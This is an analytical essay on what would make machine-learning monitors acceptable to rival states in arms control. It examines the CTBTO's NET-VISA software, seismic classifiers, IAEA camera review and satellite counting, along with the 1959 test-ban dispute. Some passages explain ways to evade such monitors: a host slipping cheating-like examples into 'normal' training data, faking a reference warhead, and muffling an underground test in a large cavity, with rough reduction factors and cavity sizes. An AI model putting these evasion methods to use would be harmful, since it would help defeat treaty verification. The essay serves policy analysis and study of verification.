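# What would make machine-learning monitors acceptable to rival states

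## What a monitor has to do when neither side trusts the other

Verification is how one party to an agreement judges whether another is complying with it. Most treaties that have limited nuclear weapons since the 1960s rely on it in some form. One state watches, counts or measures something that belongs to another and decides what the result means. The state under observation is the *host state*. The state, or sometimes the international body, that relies on the findings is the *inspecting state*. In a treaty between two rivals, each government is both host and inspector.

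For most of this history, people have made the decisions themselves, with help from fairly simple instruments. A *machine-learning monitor* moves part of that work into software, where a model trained on examples, rather than a hand-written rule, turns the measurements into a finding or an alarm. Whether rival states would accept such a monitor is an open question, both for arms control and for the agreements on AI development that some researchers now propose.

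Rival states normally start from distrust. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), a report from a disarmament centre in Vienna, points out that states verify because they lack trust, and that trust sometimes follows. The proverb Ronald Reagan made famous, "trust but verify", therefore gets the order slightly wrong. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) applies the same logic to AI, arguing that a state can rationally hold back only if it is confident enough that the other side is holding back too. Without that confidence, governments tend to plan for the worst case, which is expensive and sometimes dangerous.

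### Watching from a distance and going to look

States have two basic ways of checking each other. One is *national technical means*, a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote intelligence systems. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, relied on them entirely, because Washington and Moscow could not agree how many inspections a complete ban would need. The two agreements from the arms talks of 1969 to 1972 relied on them too. The host has to do little, usually just promise not to hide things from the other side's satellites.

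An *on-site inspection* is a visit by foreign or international inspectors under agreed rules, and it requires much more from the states involved. The essay *If you can't trust then verify* describes how, for two decades, American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and x-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked what came out of an American plant in Utah. Each side also regularly declares its missiles, bombers and launchers, and inspectors arrive at short notice to check some of the declarations. The rules can be very detailed. The inspection protocol for START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range weapons, was 74 pages long. Many agreements also allow *managed access*, in which the host may cover or withhold sensitive items within agreed limits.

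Treaties vary widely in how closely they inspect, and *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) sets out to measure this "verification intensity". Even the intrusive treaties needed little from their instruments. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that inspections under the American-Russian treaties mostly involved simple measurement. An inspector who uses a tape measure to check missiles against a list of permitted lengths does not have to question how the instrument produced its reading.

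A state doesn't need its rival's consent to use national technical means. It can run any model it likes over its own satellite pictures, and many states surely do. The rival has to accept a machine-learning monitor only when the monitor is on the rival's territory or when its findings have an agreed consequence, such as an inspection or a formal charge of cheating.

### Two ways to be wrong

Every monitor can make two errors. A *missed detection* is a violation that the monitor does not report. A *false alarm* is a report of a violation where there was none. Many automatic monitors boil a measurement down to a score *s* and raise an alarm when the score reaches some line *t*, so the chances of the two errors are

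P(missed detection) = P(*s* < *t*, given a violation)

P(false alarm) = P(*s* ≥ *t*, given no violation)

Raising the threshold *t* makes false alarms rarer and missed detections more common, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a sensor or model that better separates the scores of violations from those of innocent events can reduce both. Setting the threshold therefore means deciding which mistake is worse. A government fears missed detections when it is inspecting a rival and false alarms when it is being inspected. It would like a low threshold for its rival and a high one for itself, but a shared monitor applies the same threshold to both.

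No monitor eliminates both kinds of error, and negotiators have never required it. The working standard in arms control is "sufficient confidence", which Mayhew and colleagues describe as political rather than technical. A verification system should detect a significant violation with acceptable probability. Each government decides what "significant" and "acceptable" mean before the two sides negotiate an agreed standard. Mayhew and colleagues compare a ten per cent violation in an arsenal of 4,000 warheads with the same share of 100. The first is 400 hidden warheads and the second only ten, but the ten matter far more because the honest side has so few left to set against them. An error rate that both governments accept in one treaty may therefore be intolerable in the next.

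### What changes when the rule is learned

A seismometer records ground motion, and so picks up underground nuclear explosions as well as earthquakes. From its trace seismologists compute a magnitude with a formula that anyone can look up:

*m*<sub>b</sub> = log<sub>10</sub>(*A*/*T*) + *Q*(Δ, *h*)

Here *A* is the size of the ground motion, *T* is the period of the wave in seconds, and *Q* is a correction, taken from a published table, for the distance Δ and depth *h* of the event. Two hostile governments can both do this calculation on the same trace. If their answers differ, they can check whether they read *A* differently or used different tables for *Q*. Governments did argue for years over how to convert such a magnitude into an explosive yield, but both sides could see the numbers they were arguing about.

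A trained model could replace the formula. To build one, developers collect several thousand old recordings, label each as an earthquake, a mine blast or a nuclear test, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes the resulting rule, so negotiators cannot strike out a clause or haggle over a constant, though they can bargain over the training examples, the training procedure and the exams the finished model has to pass. These affect the rule only indirectly.

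The rival states will also struggle to interpret a large neural network, because it holds millions of numbers and few of them correspond to anything a diplomat could object to. The problem is probably the model's size rather than machine learning as such. A logistic regression with two inputs, about the simplest trained model, has only three numbers, which would fit easily in a treaty annex. But larger models often do better on messy measurements, so states would be tempted to use them. Mayhew and colleagues observe that host and inspector share an interest in a method that is familiar and easy to explain to decision-makers, facility managers and the public. They raise this as a difficulty even for zero-knowledge protocols, which prove that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Those protocols come with a proof, while a large trained model usually has only a test score to support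 it.

A learned rule also depends on where its examples come from. If most of the recordings come from one test site, the model may learn the geology of that site and misjudge events elsewhere. If the host provides the examples of "normal" activity, it can include a few that resemble the cheating it plans, and the model will learn to treat them as normal. The inspecting state may have excellent examples but refuse to share them because they would reveal what its intelligence services can see.

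Nuclear verification already has a small version of this problem. Some proposed systems for checking warheads use a *template*, meaning that inspectors take radiation measurements of one reference warhead and compare every later item with them. If the host could pass off a fake as the reference, all its other fakes would match. One safeguard is to pick the reference at random from the declared stockpile. That works for a single object, but it is much less clear how to draw a random and genuine sample of everything a country's mines, laboratories or data centres normally do.

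Finally, retraining a model can change its verdict on the same measurement, so an event that passed without comment in spring might count as a suspected violation in autumn. Under a treaty with a written threshold, states would have to negotiate a change like that. States could avoid the problem by freezing the model, but ordinary activity in the host country keeps changing, so a frozen model gradually becomes out of date.

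### What each side has to believe

For both sides to accept a monitor, the inspecting state must believe that the monitor will report violations, and the host state must believe that it will report only violations and reveal nothing else.

Nuclear negotiators already have a procedure for each of these tests. *Authentication* assures the inspecting state that a device and its software work as agreed and that nobody has rigged them. *Certification* assures the host that the device leaks no secrets and is safe to use in its facility. To serve both sides, an *information barrier*, which can be hardware or software, processes secret measurements and releases only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. Researchers have worked on such systems for decades and some are fairly mature, but according to Mayhew and colleagues no treaty has yet used one.

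A monitor has to be hard to fool without revealing the inspected state's secrets, and these requirements conflict. Suppose a detector accepts an object as a warhead if its radiation falls within certain ranges. Narrowing the ranges makes it harder to pass off some other radioactive object as a warhead, but it also tells the inspector more about the weapon's design. States have real reasons for secrecy, since declarations that let a rival verify where missiles are would also help it target them.

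The host needs a monitor that neither accuses it falsely nor reveals its secrets, and a monitor can meet one requirement and fail the other. A model might never raise a false alarm but still leak secrets through its scores or logs, or it might output only a single bit from behind a perfect barrier and still be wrong. The nuclear designs only partly address this second problem. Because the barrier hides the measurements from the inspector, the host can't use them to defend itself without disclosing what the barrier was there to protect.

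Cryptography can help with some of this. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and show the other party the result, with assurance that the right code ran on the right data. That assurance is nearly enough when the treaty rule is simple arithmetic. It is less adequate when the rule is learned, because it doesn't show whether the model's judgement is good.

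### An agency's inspectors and a rival's

Nuclear verification includes two quite different arrangements, which people who use it as a model for AI verification often confuse. *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay on what AI researchers can learn from nuclear verification (Panda and McKeon, 2026), calls them intra-state and inter-state verification. In intra-state verification, an outside agency looks inside a country for signs that someone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this to check that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. In inter-state verification, the parties to an arms control agreement judge each other's conduct under rules they have negotiated. Inter-state verification has no standard form and can be highly intrusive or entirely remote.

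The IAEA wants to know whether a country's declaration is complete, so it needs wide access and a suspicious frame of mind, while rivals in an arms treaty mostly want to know whether the declared numbers are right. Countries under IAEA safeguards are mainly protecting industrial know-how, while rivals are protecting the design and location of weapons they may one day use on each other. A rival that is unhappy with the inspections can also retaliate against the other side's inspectors, which a country under IAEA safeguards cannot do.

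The distinction affects who could run a machine-learning monitor. An agency could own the model, keep the training data from many countries and take responsibility for updates. Two rivals have no such owner unless they create one. Proposals for AI do not always say which arrangement they mean. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, suggests that international inspectors might visit data centres to count chips and set up cameras, perhaps under an arrangement like START. But under START, Americans and Russians inspected each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise puts the United States and China at the head of a coalition that would cap the computation used to train AI models, with chip tracking as a main check. This would be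 a bargain between rivals, but its method looks a lot like the IAEA's accounting for uranium.

Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each type: the modern IAEA inspections, the American-Russian inspections, and the worldwide sensor network built for the nuclear test ban. The IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, most seriously in Iraq before 1991, and the agency gained wider powers as a result. The strong systems' record is limited evidence, because Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious cheating against them, and nobody can count the violations that went unnoticed. Panda and McKeon judge that the main obstacles to strong verification have always been political, with technology a lesser limit, and they expect the same for AI.

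### Where things stand

At the end of 2026, the largest powers have no treaty with one another that a machine-learning monitor could help verify. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each inspect the other, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. That left the two arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century (Guterres, *Statement by the Secretary-General*, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep to the central limits while the two sides worked on a new framework. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blames the failure to extend the treaty on the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up,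 and doubts that a model made for two superpowers will work for three. Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). No treaty limits AI development either. Washington and Beijing agreed in September on an AI dialogue and incident channel, but without verification or enforcement (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026).

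## Where machine learning already does monitoring work

The closest thing to a machine-learning monitor that rival states already share is the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. Since 1996, 187 states have signed the treaty, including the United States, Russia and China, but it has never entered into force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. In the meantime, a preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the network, and some of the network's software learns from past data.

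Nuclear inspectors also use machine learning, mostly to review surveillance footage, and researchers want to use it to count missiles and bombers in satellite images.

### Finding events for the test-ban treaty

The International Monitoring System is a worldwide network of stations that record ground motion, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the planned 321 stations had been certified by the end of 2025. Their data go to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where software has to turn a constant stream of signals into a list of events.

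In the first stage, a program that uses no machine learning compares the average strength of each station's signal over a short recent window with its average over a longer one. When the ratio jumps, the program records a *detection*, with the wave's time, strength, direction of origin and apparent speed. One large earthquake can produce detections at dozens of stations, and several at each, because different kinds of wave travel at different speeds. Wind, traffic and quarries add many more.

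The next stage, network processing, is harder because software must work out which detections belong to the same event. The older program, Global Association, has run since 2001 with only minor changes. It divides the Earth into grid cells and collects the combinations of detections that could have come from each cell. This yields many overlapping candidate events, which the program sorts out using a large set of parameters that engineers must tune by hand.

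NET-VISA (Network Processing Vertically Integrated Seismic Analysis) does the same job with a probability model of how events cause detections. The model covers how often events occur in each place, how likely each station is to notice an event of a given size and distance, and how many false detections each station tends to produce. The travel times of the waves come from the same published physics that the older program uses. The software learns mainly the statistics around that physics, from bulletins that human analysts have already corrected. For example, it describes the gap *x* between a wave's predicted and measured arrival time with the curve

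f(*x*) = (1/2*b*) exp(−|*x* − μ|/*b*)

where μ is the station's usual bias and *b* its usual spread. An arrival that misses the prediction by three times the usual spread lowers the logarithm of the event's probability by three. That counts against the event but does not rule it out.

The software then looks for the set of events that best explains all the detections together:

1. It treats each detection as a possible first wave from some event and proposes events that would account for it.
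2. It attaches detections to the events that explain them best, or leaves them as noise.
3. It tries 100 random changes to each event's place, depth, time and magnitude, and keeps the best version. Steps 2 and 3 alternate until the events stop improving much.
4. It deletes any event with a score below one.

The score is a ratio of two probabilities:

score = P(the event happened and caused these detections) / P(no event happened, and the detections are noise or the tail of an earlier wave)

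NET-VISA produces a list of events with a time, place, depth and magnitude for each. It does not identify whether an event was a bomb.

The data centre issues three automatic lists of events, about one, four and six hours after the signals arrive. A suspicious explosion would first show up in these lists (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023, *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*). Analysts then review the six-hour list, removing events that never happened, separating events the software merged and adding ones it missed. The centre publishes the reviewed bulletin about two days after the signals arrive.

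A government planning a secret test might choose a region with few earthquakes, where a model that relies on the locations of past earthquakes might classify the signals as noise. The designers therefore gave every point on Earth some probability of an event. When they reran the data from 2013, North Korea's weapon test that year scored 821.5 on a logarithmic scale, and its location contributed only −12.7. The least favourable location in the year's results contributed −23.8. The location penalty is therefore trivial for a well-recorded explosion, but it could matter more for a very small test that only a few stations pick up, which is the kind a cheating state would prefer.

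### How much better the new software is

*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that NET-VISA misses 60 per cent fewer events than the older program. Results from routine operation are close to that. Between July 2018 and July 2019, NET-VISA's automatic list contained 86 per cent of the events in the reviewed bulletin and the older program's list contained 70 per cent, so the share of missed events fell from about 30 to 14 per cent.

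Fifty-three per cent of the entries on NET-VISA's list and 56 per cent of those on the older program's list never reached the bulletin. Some of these were real events that were too small, or registered at too few stations, to qualify.

The comparison probably favours the older program, because analysts built the bulletin by starting from its list. A fairer test uses events that seismologists elsewhere had confirmed and located to within five kilometres. For 2013, NET-VISA found more of these than either the older program or the analysts' bulletin. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, by Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, compares periods of 1,200 days before and after analysts began using the software. Analysts recorded 4.6 per cent more events afterwards, or about seven more a day. This comparison can't fully separate the software's effect from changes in seismic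 activity, although the team added an earlier control period to reduce that problem.

Nearly all of these events are earthquakes. Since the treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested nuclear weapons, and the older program detected every North Korean test. The gains therefore show that NET-VISA misses fewer small earthquakes. That is good evidence that it would also miss fewer small explosions, but it has found no known nuclear test that the older program missed.

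### Sixteen years from workshop to approval

The idea for NET-VISA came out of a 2009 workshop. The program began running beside the older one in July 2017, and since January 2018 all analysts have used it as an extra source of candidate events after finishing the older program's list. In 2025 the states' technical body, Working Group B, approved NET-VISA as the starting point for analysts' review and agreed that authorised users in member states should also receive its list. The CTBTO calls this a major advance in automated detection.

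The version that the states approved differs from the one analysts had been using in how often it learns. The earlier version recalculated most of its seismic statistics every week from the previous 60 days of corrected bulletins. Developers chose 60 days by testing several windows and scoring the results, and a false event counted one tenth as much as a missed one. That weighting is sensible when an analyst can delete a false event, but it would be much more contentious if each false event reached a foreign ministry as an accusation.

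*Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes learning statistics from five to ten years of data and then keeping them fixed for a year or longer, to make the results more consistent than with weekly learning. The approved version uses these long-term statistics, which will take longer to reflect changes at the stations. In 2025 alone, the CTBTO worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate equipment at certified stations.

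NET-VISA had several advantages that a monitor between two hostile governments might lack. An international organisation owns it, member states can get the underlying data, and much of the model is textbook seismology. States also had eight years to watch it run alongside the program it was meant to replace. A bad entry on its list takes up some of an analyst's time but triggers nothing else.

### Neural networks that read the raw signal

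NET-VISA works from detections that a simpler program has already extracted, but neural networks can work directly from the recording. The model in *Evaluating Physics Informed Neural Network Performance for Seismic Discrimination* (2024), for example, takes 50 seconds of ground motion in three directions from a single station. Three layers reduce the recording to 128 numbers, and the final layers turn those into two probabilities, one for an earthquake and one for an explosion. Nobody specifies what the 128 numbers should measure, so the model is much closer than NET-VISA to the uninterpretable rule that would worry a negotiator.

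Simpler models can sometimes compete with neural networks at classifying seismic events. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) tested how well several models could classify recordings from the US Pacific Northwest as earthquakes, explosions or surface events. Two of the three best were neural networks, and the third was a simpler kind of model.

*Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025) comes closest to what a test-ban monitor would need, because its seven categories include nuclear explosions. The best of its seven methods, a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees), reached an accuracy of 93.5 per cent. Analysts in Vienna record around 130 events a day, so a classifier that got 6.5 per cent of them wrong would make eight or nine mistakes daily. Most might be harmless confusions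 between kinds of earthquake, but even one false report of a nuclear explosion a month would be hard for member states to accept, and a single accuracy figure does not show how often to expect one.

These models also have to work on recordings unlike the ones they learned from. Thorossian (2026), in *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation*, argues that better accuracy on a fixed dataset is not enough for operational use, because stations are added and background noise changes. *Evaluating PhaseNet on Teleseismic Data with MsPASS* (2026) describes the same difficulty as a key challenge for neural networks that mark when a wave arrives, and tests one of them, PhaseNet, on distant earthquakes recorded by a dense American network. Distance matters for the test ban because the station nearest a secret explosion may be in another country.

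### Surveillance footage from nuclear sites

The IAEA has too much to monitor and too few people to do it. At the end of June 2025, it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. By its own count, its safeguards department has around 870 staff, including a core group of about 275 inspectors. Inspectors cannot stay permanently at every store of nuclear material, so cameras record what happens between visits. Someone then has to check the recordings for movements that don't match what the operator declared.

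A machine-learning model can make the first pass through surveillance recordings, picking out moments that might matter, which an inspector then reviews. The IAEA reports that AI already helps analyze safeguards information and review surveillance footage, and the agency expects to use it more.

The clearest performance figure comes from the European Union, whose own inspectorate, Euratom, checks nuclear material in member states. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, reports in *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) that its tool cuts the number of events inspectors must review by 98 per cent and that Euratom is now deploying it.

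The Joint Research Centre adds that the tool still finds everything that matters. That claim is more important, but the 98 per cent figure cannot support it because it measures only the labour saved. A model that discarded 98 per cent of events at random would save just as much. To show that the tool is safe, its developers need to run it on footage in which they already know about every relevant movement, including staged attempts to hide one, and count how many it misses. Suitable footage is scarce, and developers cannot just use a model that someone else has trained on similar scenes. Specialists from the Commission and the IAEA have built a training tool partly for that reason.

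The IAEA looks for signs of undeclared activity at nuclear facilities by comparing satellite radar images taken at different times. This relies mainly on measuring changes in the radar echo, which does not require a trained model, though one could help sort the results.

States have objected to little of this, probably because they had already accepted the cameras and the software only takes over the first review of the footage. Alvira's *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process* (2025) suggests safeguards as a less political way to bring AI into talks on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where AI in the command of nuclear weapons would meet much more resistance. But the treaty's 2026 review conference failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

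### Counting bombers and missiles from orbit

Three months before New START expired, *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposed a successor treaty that would keep New START's limits but drop on-site inspections, because Russia would no longer accept them. Morić works at Princeton and Korda at the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear arsenals.

One proposal, called "cooperative technical means", builds on national technical means, but the host would actively expose its weapons to the other side's satellites. To monitor bombers, for example, radar satellites, which see through cloud and darkness, would pass over air bases regularly, and software would find the aircraft, sort them by type and count the nuclear bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to read a code painted on each bomber. Human inspectors, working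 remotely, would then compare the codes with the host's declaration.

Some of this already works and some of it exists only on paper:

| Task | Shown with real images | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Count aircraft at a base | Software found and classified aircraft in 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base | Regular counts of nuclear bombers as a treaty check |
| Identify a particular bomber | Nothing yet from orbit; the fin that marks a nuclear-capable B-52 is about one pixel long in the best commercial images | Large codes on wings or fuselage |
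| See whether a silo or submarine tube holds a missile | Commercial images show the inside of open silos and tubes, but not clearly enough to be sure | The host opens doors that the other side has chosen, during a satellite pass |
| Count warheads on a missile | Nothing from orbit; the illustrations come from the ground | The host uncovers the missile's front section during a pass |
| Notice traffic at a warhead store | Radar comparisons revealed vehicle tracks near a Russian base and at a Canadian electricity substation | Software alerts, helped by sand, chains or reflectors on the access roads |

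Software has the best-demonstrated role in the first row, but even there Morić and Korda give examples without error rates. A negotiator would want to know how often the software confuses a bomber with a transport plane or counts an inflatable decoy. For silos and submarines, image resolution is the main limit. Commercial images resolve details of about 30 centimetres, and in one picture of open submarine tubes, the bumps could be either missile canisters or protective seals. A classified photograph that President Trump published in 2019 showed that American military satellites can resolve about 10 centimetres. No satellite can distinguish a nuclear warhead on a missile from a dummy.

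Morić and Korda are mostly candid about the gaps, though their claims vary. In one place they suggest that the cooperative measures could give as much mutual transparency as New START did. In another they expect a lower chance of catching cheats at first and hope that the gap narrows as observations build up, which is easier to defend. Their best evidence is that in January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation, the US government judged with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. Washington used all its intelligence sources to reach that judgement, so it is weak evidence for a system of satellites and counting software. It supports the more modest argument that a large build-up is hard to hide.

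Under the proposal, a rival would largely not need to accept the model, because each side would run its own software on its own or commercial images. The host would have to accept only the satellite passes and the paint. If the software flagged a missing bomber, the inspecting state could show the host a commercial photograph, and they could argue about that. Neural networks for checking warheads or monitoring AI data centres would be harder to accept because the equipment might have to be installed inside the host's facilities.

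### Why people still make the finding

None of these models decides whether a state has cheated. The data centre in Vienna passes its results to member states "for their assessment", in the CTBTO's words. IAEA and Euratom inspectors review the footage the software picks out. Morić and Korda want a joint commission, like the one under New START, to settle disputes.

One reason for this is that the automatic output contains too many mistakes to act on. An analyst can usefully start from an automatic list on which half the entries never reach the final bulletin, but no government would base a charge of cheating on it. Another reason is that such a charge rarely rests on one observation. Morić and Korda think that verification works by noticing inconsistencies over a long period, and that a refusal to explain something is a better sign of cheating than anything an inspector is likely to see.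 A model that scores a single image cannot ask the host for an explanation or judge whether the answer is evasive.

There is also pressure to automate more. *Machine learning, deep learning and high-performance computing* (Burnaev, 2025), a keynote at the CTBTO's 2025 science conference, listed automated decision-making among the expected advances that could improve accuracy and shorten response times. Faster responses would help a state that wants to send inspectors before radioactive gas disperses. But a test-ban monitor mainly needs speed to find the event, and the software already does that within hours.

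The division of labour is blurred, however, because sorting determines what people see. If a filter removes 98 per cent of events, an inspector will probably never look at a violation among them. Seismic analysts face a less obvious version of this problem. NET-VISA learns from bulletins that analysts have corrected, and once analysts start from its list, its suggestions will help shape the bulletins it learns from next. Events that it tends to miss could then disappear from its training data unless analysts find them some other way. Analysts also make mistakes and have limited time to search. When the data centre's staff described the routine in 2020, analysts searched by hand for missed events mainly when they noticed a strong unexplained signal during other work.

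## How the detection threshold became a dispute between governments

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear testing but could not agree on underground tests, partly because their scientists disagreed about how small an explosion a monitoring network would detect. The model they disputed was fitted to data, as a neural network is, but it was far simpler. It was a straight line with two constants, which any delegate could recalculate by hand.

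### One explosion to go on

From 1946 the United States held that any arms agreement needed a working control system, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first. In 1957 both governments began to see a test ban as a manageable step. President Eisenhower wanted scientists to work out the monitoring before any political talks. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, called this a delaying tactic, but accepted it about a month after Eisenhower wrote to him in April 1958.

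Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, did not expect the American scientists to need political guidance. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), Washington sent an opponent of a test ban, a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman. That choice of delegates suggests that Washington was less sure than Dulles.

The Conference of Experts brought scientists from eight countries to Geneva in July and August 1958. They reviewed ways of detecting explosions in the air, under water and underground, and found underground explosions the hardest to detect. They had seismic measurements from only one underground explosion, an American test named Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons, or 1,700 tonnes of TNT. Its signal is difficult to pick out from the noise on a recording from Fairbanks, Alaska.

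The experts needed to know how the seismic magnitude *M* of an explosion depends on its yield *Y*. The usual model is a straight line against the logarithm of the yield:

*M* = *a* + *b* log<sub>10</sub> *Y*

Data from one explosion could not determine both unknowns, so the experts had to choose the slope *b* on other grounds and extrapolate. They still agreed that an effective control system was technically feasible. They estimated that about 10,000 earthquakes a year would be larger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The diplomats began negotiating on 31 October 1958.

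### Two lines through the same explosions

That same month the United States finished Hardtack II, a series of 37 tests. Seven were underground, and five of those produced significant seismic waves. In January 1959 American negotiators reported that small explosions were considerably harder to detect and to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. In November they sent their scientists to another meeting, Technical Working Group 2.

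The American seismologist Carl Romney fitted the new measurements with

*M* = 3.65 + log<sub>10</sub> *Y*

where *Y* is in kilotons. The Soviet scientists left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some of the magnitudes and preferred

*M* = 4.2 + (2/3) log<sub>10</sub> *Y*

At 1 kiloton the logarithm is zero, so the American line gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet line 4.2. The gap of 0.55 looks small. But a network has to pick the explosion out from all the earthquakes of similar size, and earthquakes become about ten times commoner for each unit that the magnitude drops. If *N*(*M*) is the yearly number of earthquakes above magnitude *M*, then

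*N*(3.65) / *N*(4.2) = 10<sup>0.55</sup> ≈ 3.5

The American delegation estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a 1-kiloton explosion, and the Soviet delegation estimated 7,400. The American figure is 3.4 times the Soviet one, and the two formulas account for nearly all of that difference. In their final report, the Soviet scientists lowered their figure to 3,000. The formulas cannot explain the new figure, because a ratio above eight would need a gap of more than 0.9 magnitude units. The Soviet side presumably also changed how it counted or measured earthquakes.

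The two lines drift further apart as the explosions get smaller:

| Yield | Magnitude, American line | Magnitude, Soviet line | Look-alike earthquakes, American count divided by Soviet count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 kilotons | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1 |
| 10 kilotons | 4.65 | 4.87 | 1.6 |
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 kiloton | 2.65 | 3.53 | 7.6 |

The delegations disagreed most about the yields that a cheating state would be most likely to try, where the evidence was also thinnest. The Soviet scientists had dropped the smaller explosions, so they could reach a figure for 1 kiloton only by extending their line below the data they had kept. The American line used those explosions but relied on a handful of tests at one site in Nevada. The rock around an explosion affects the size of its signal, and Washington and Moscow argued about that effect for years after 1974.

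### Which readings count

The largest disputes were about which magnitudes to use. For Blanca, a 22-kiloton test in October 1958, the American scientists calculated an average magnitude of 4.8 and the Soviet scientists 5.1. Earthquakes are about ten times as common for each one-unit drop in magnitude, so using the Soviet figure instead of the American one halves the number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for a test of that size.

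Yurii Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, got the higher figure partly by excluding stations. He wanted to drop two in southern California, Woody and Barrett, because they gave much lower readings than the others. He also wanted to drop every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, because they lay in a "shadow zone" where he considered magnitudes unreliable. Romney replied that seismology did not justify this. The American mathematician John Tukey added that almost any other statistician would look at someone who worked like this "in a very peculiar way".

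Riznichenko was right that a careful experimenter discards bad readings. The weakness in the Soviet case is that dropping stations because their readings are low guarantees a higher average. The distance rule was easier to defend because anyone could state it without looking at the readings. But the two sides had not agreed on a rule for excluding stations before the data came in, so each could suspect the other of choosing a rule for the result it produced.

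The two sides also disagreed about the instrument. The Americans had recorded Hardtack II on a seismograph designed by Hugo Benioff, which they thought was the best available for these waves. The Soviet delegation said that both sides had agreed on a different and better device in 1958, so the new data were essentially irrelevant. The American chairman, James Fisk, answered that no existing seismograph, Soviet ones included, met the 1958 specification. That seems a fair reply, but it means the governments had agreed on how a network would perform when nobody had made the instruments for it.

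Even the meaning of "magnitude" was open to argument. Charles Richter had defined his scale only for nearby earthquakes, and seismologists had extended it to distant ones in ways that did not quite match, leaving three scales with no settled conversion between them. Riznichenko hinted that the Americans had picked the scale that gave the lowest numbers. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, complained that the discussion was turning into horse-trading.

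By the end, every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the American delegation included both supporters and opponents of a test ban. Barth finds no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and nothing in the American instructions that told delegates to play up disagreement. A competent scientist could defend several answers from the data. American officials feared secret tests, Soviet officials feared losing the treaty, and each delegation settled on the answer that fitted its government's fear.

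Anyone who trains a model chooses which examples to keep, how to label them and which sensors to trust. Scientists made the same choices in 1959, and each choice visibly affected one of two constants. In a neural network, the effects would be spread over millions of numbers, so rival scientists would find it much harder to work out why their models disagreed.

### Muffled explosions

The Americans also brought a theory to Geneva that threatened the whole negotiation. In 1958, scientists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, had calculated that a state could hide an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. A blast in a tight hole crushes the surrounding rock and drives a strong wave outwards, but in a big enough cavity the pressure on the walls is much lower and the rock mostly springs back. RAND estimated that this effect, called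 *decoupling*, could reduce the seismic signal by a factor of 300, making a 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, look like a 1-kiloton one.

Fedorov at first refused to discuss the theory. His colleagues then argued that a cavity would make essentially no difference, or might even strengthen the signal. Fedorov also attacked Albert Latter, who had helped develop the theory, for publishing a case against a test ban. That was a reasonable ground for suspicion, but the physicist Hans Bethe, who openly supported arms control, defended the theory too.

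Later experiments showed that Latter and Bethe were right about the effect but that RAND's figure was too high. The largest reduction on record is a factor of 70, in a salt dome, according to a 2012 US National Academies report (summarised in Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The academies expected a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock. Long, narrow cavities like tunnels work less well, with a factor of about five to ten in trials with chemical explosives (Kitov 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*). The Soviet Union hid a muffled nuclear test from seismologists abroad.

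Hiding a nuclear test in an underground cavity is difficult. Kitov estimates that hiding an explosion of about 1 kiloton takes a cavity roughly 20 metres in radius. The tester would have to remove more than 33,000 cubic metres of rock without anyone noticing, and radioactive gas may still leak through cracks.

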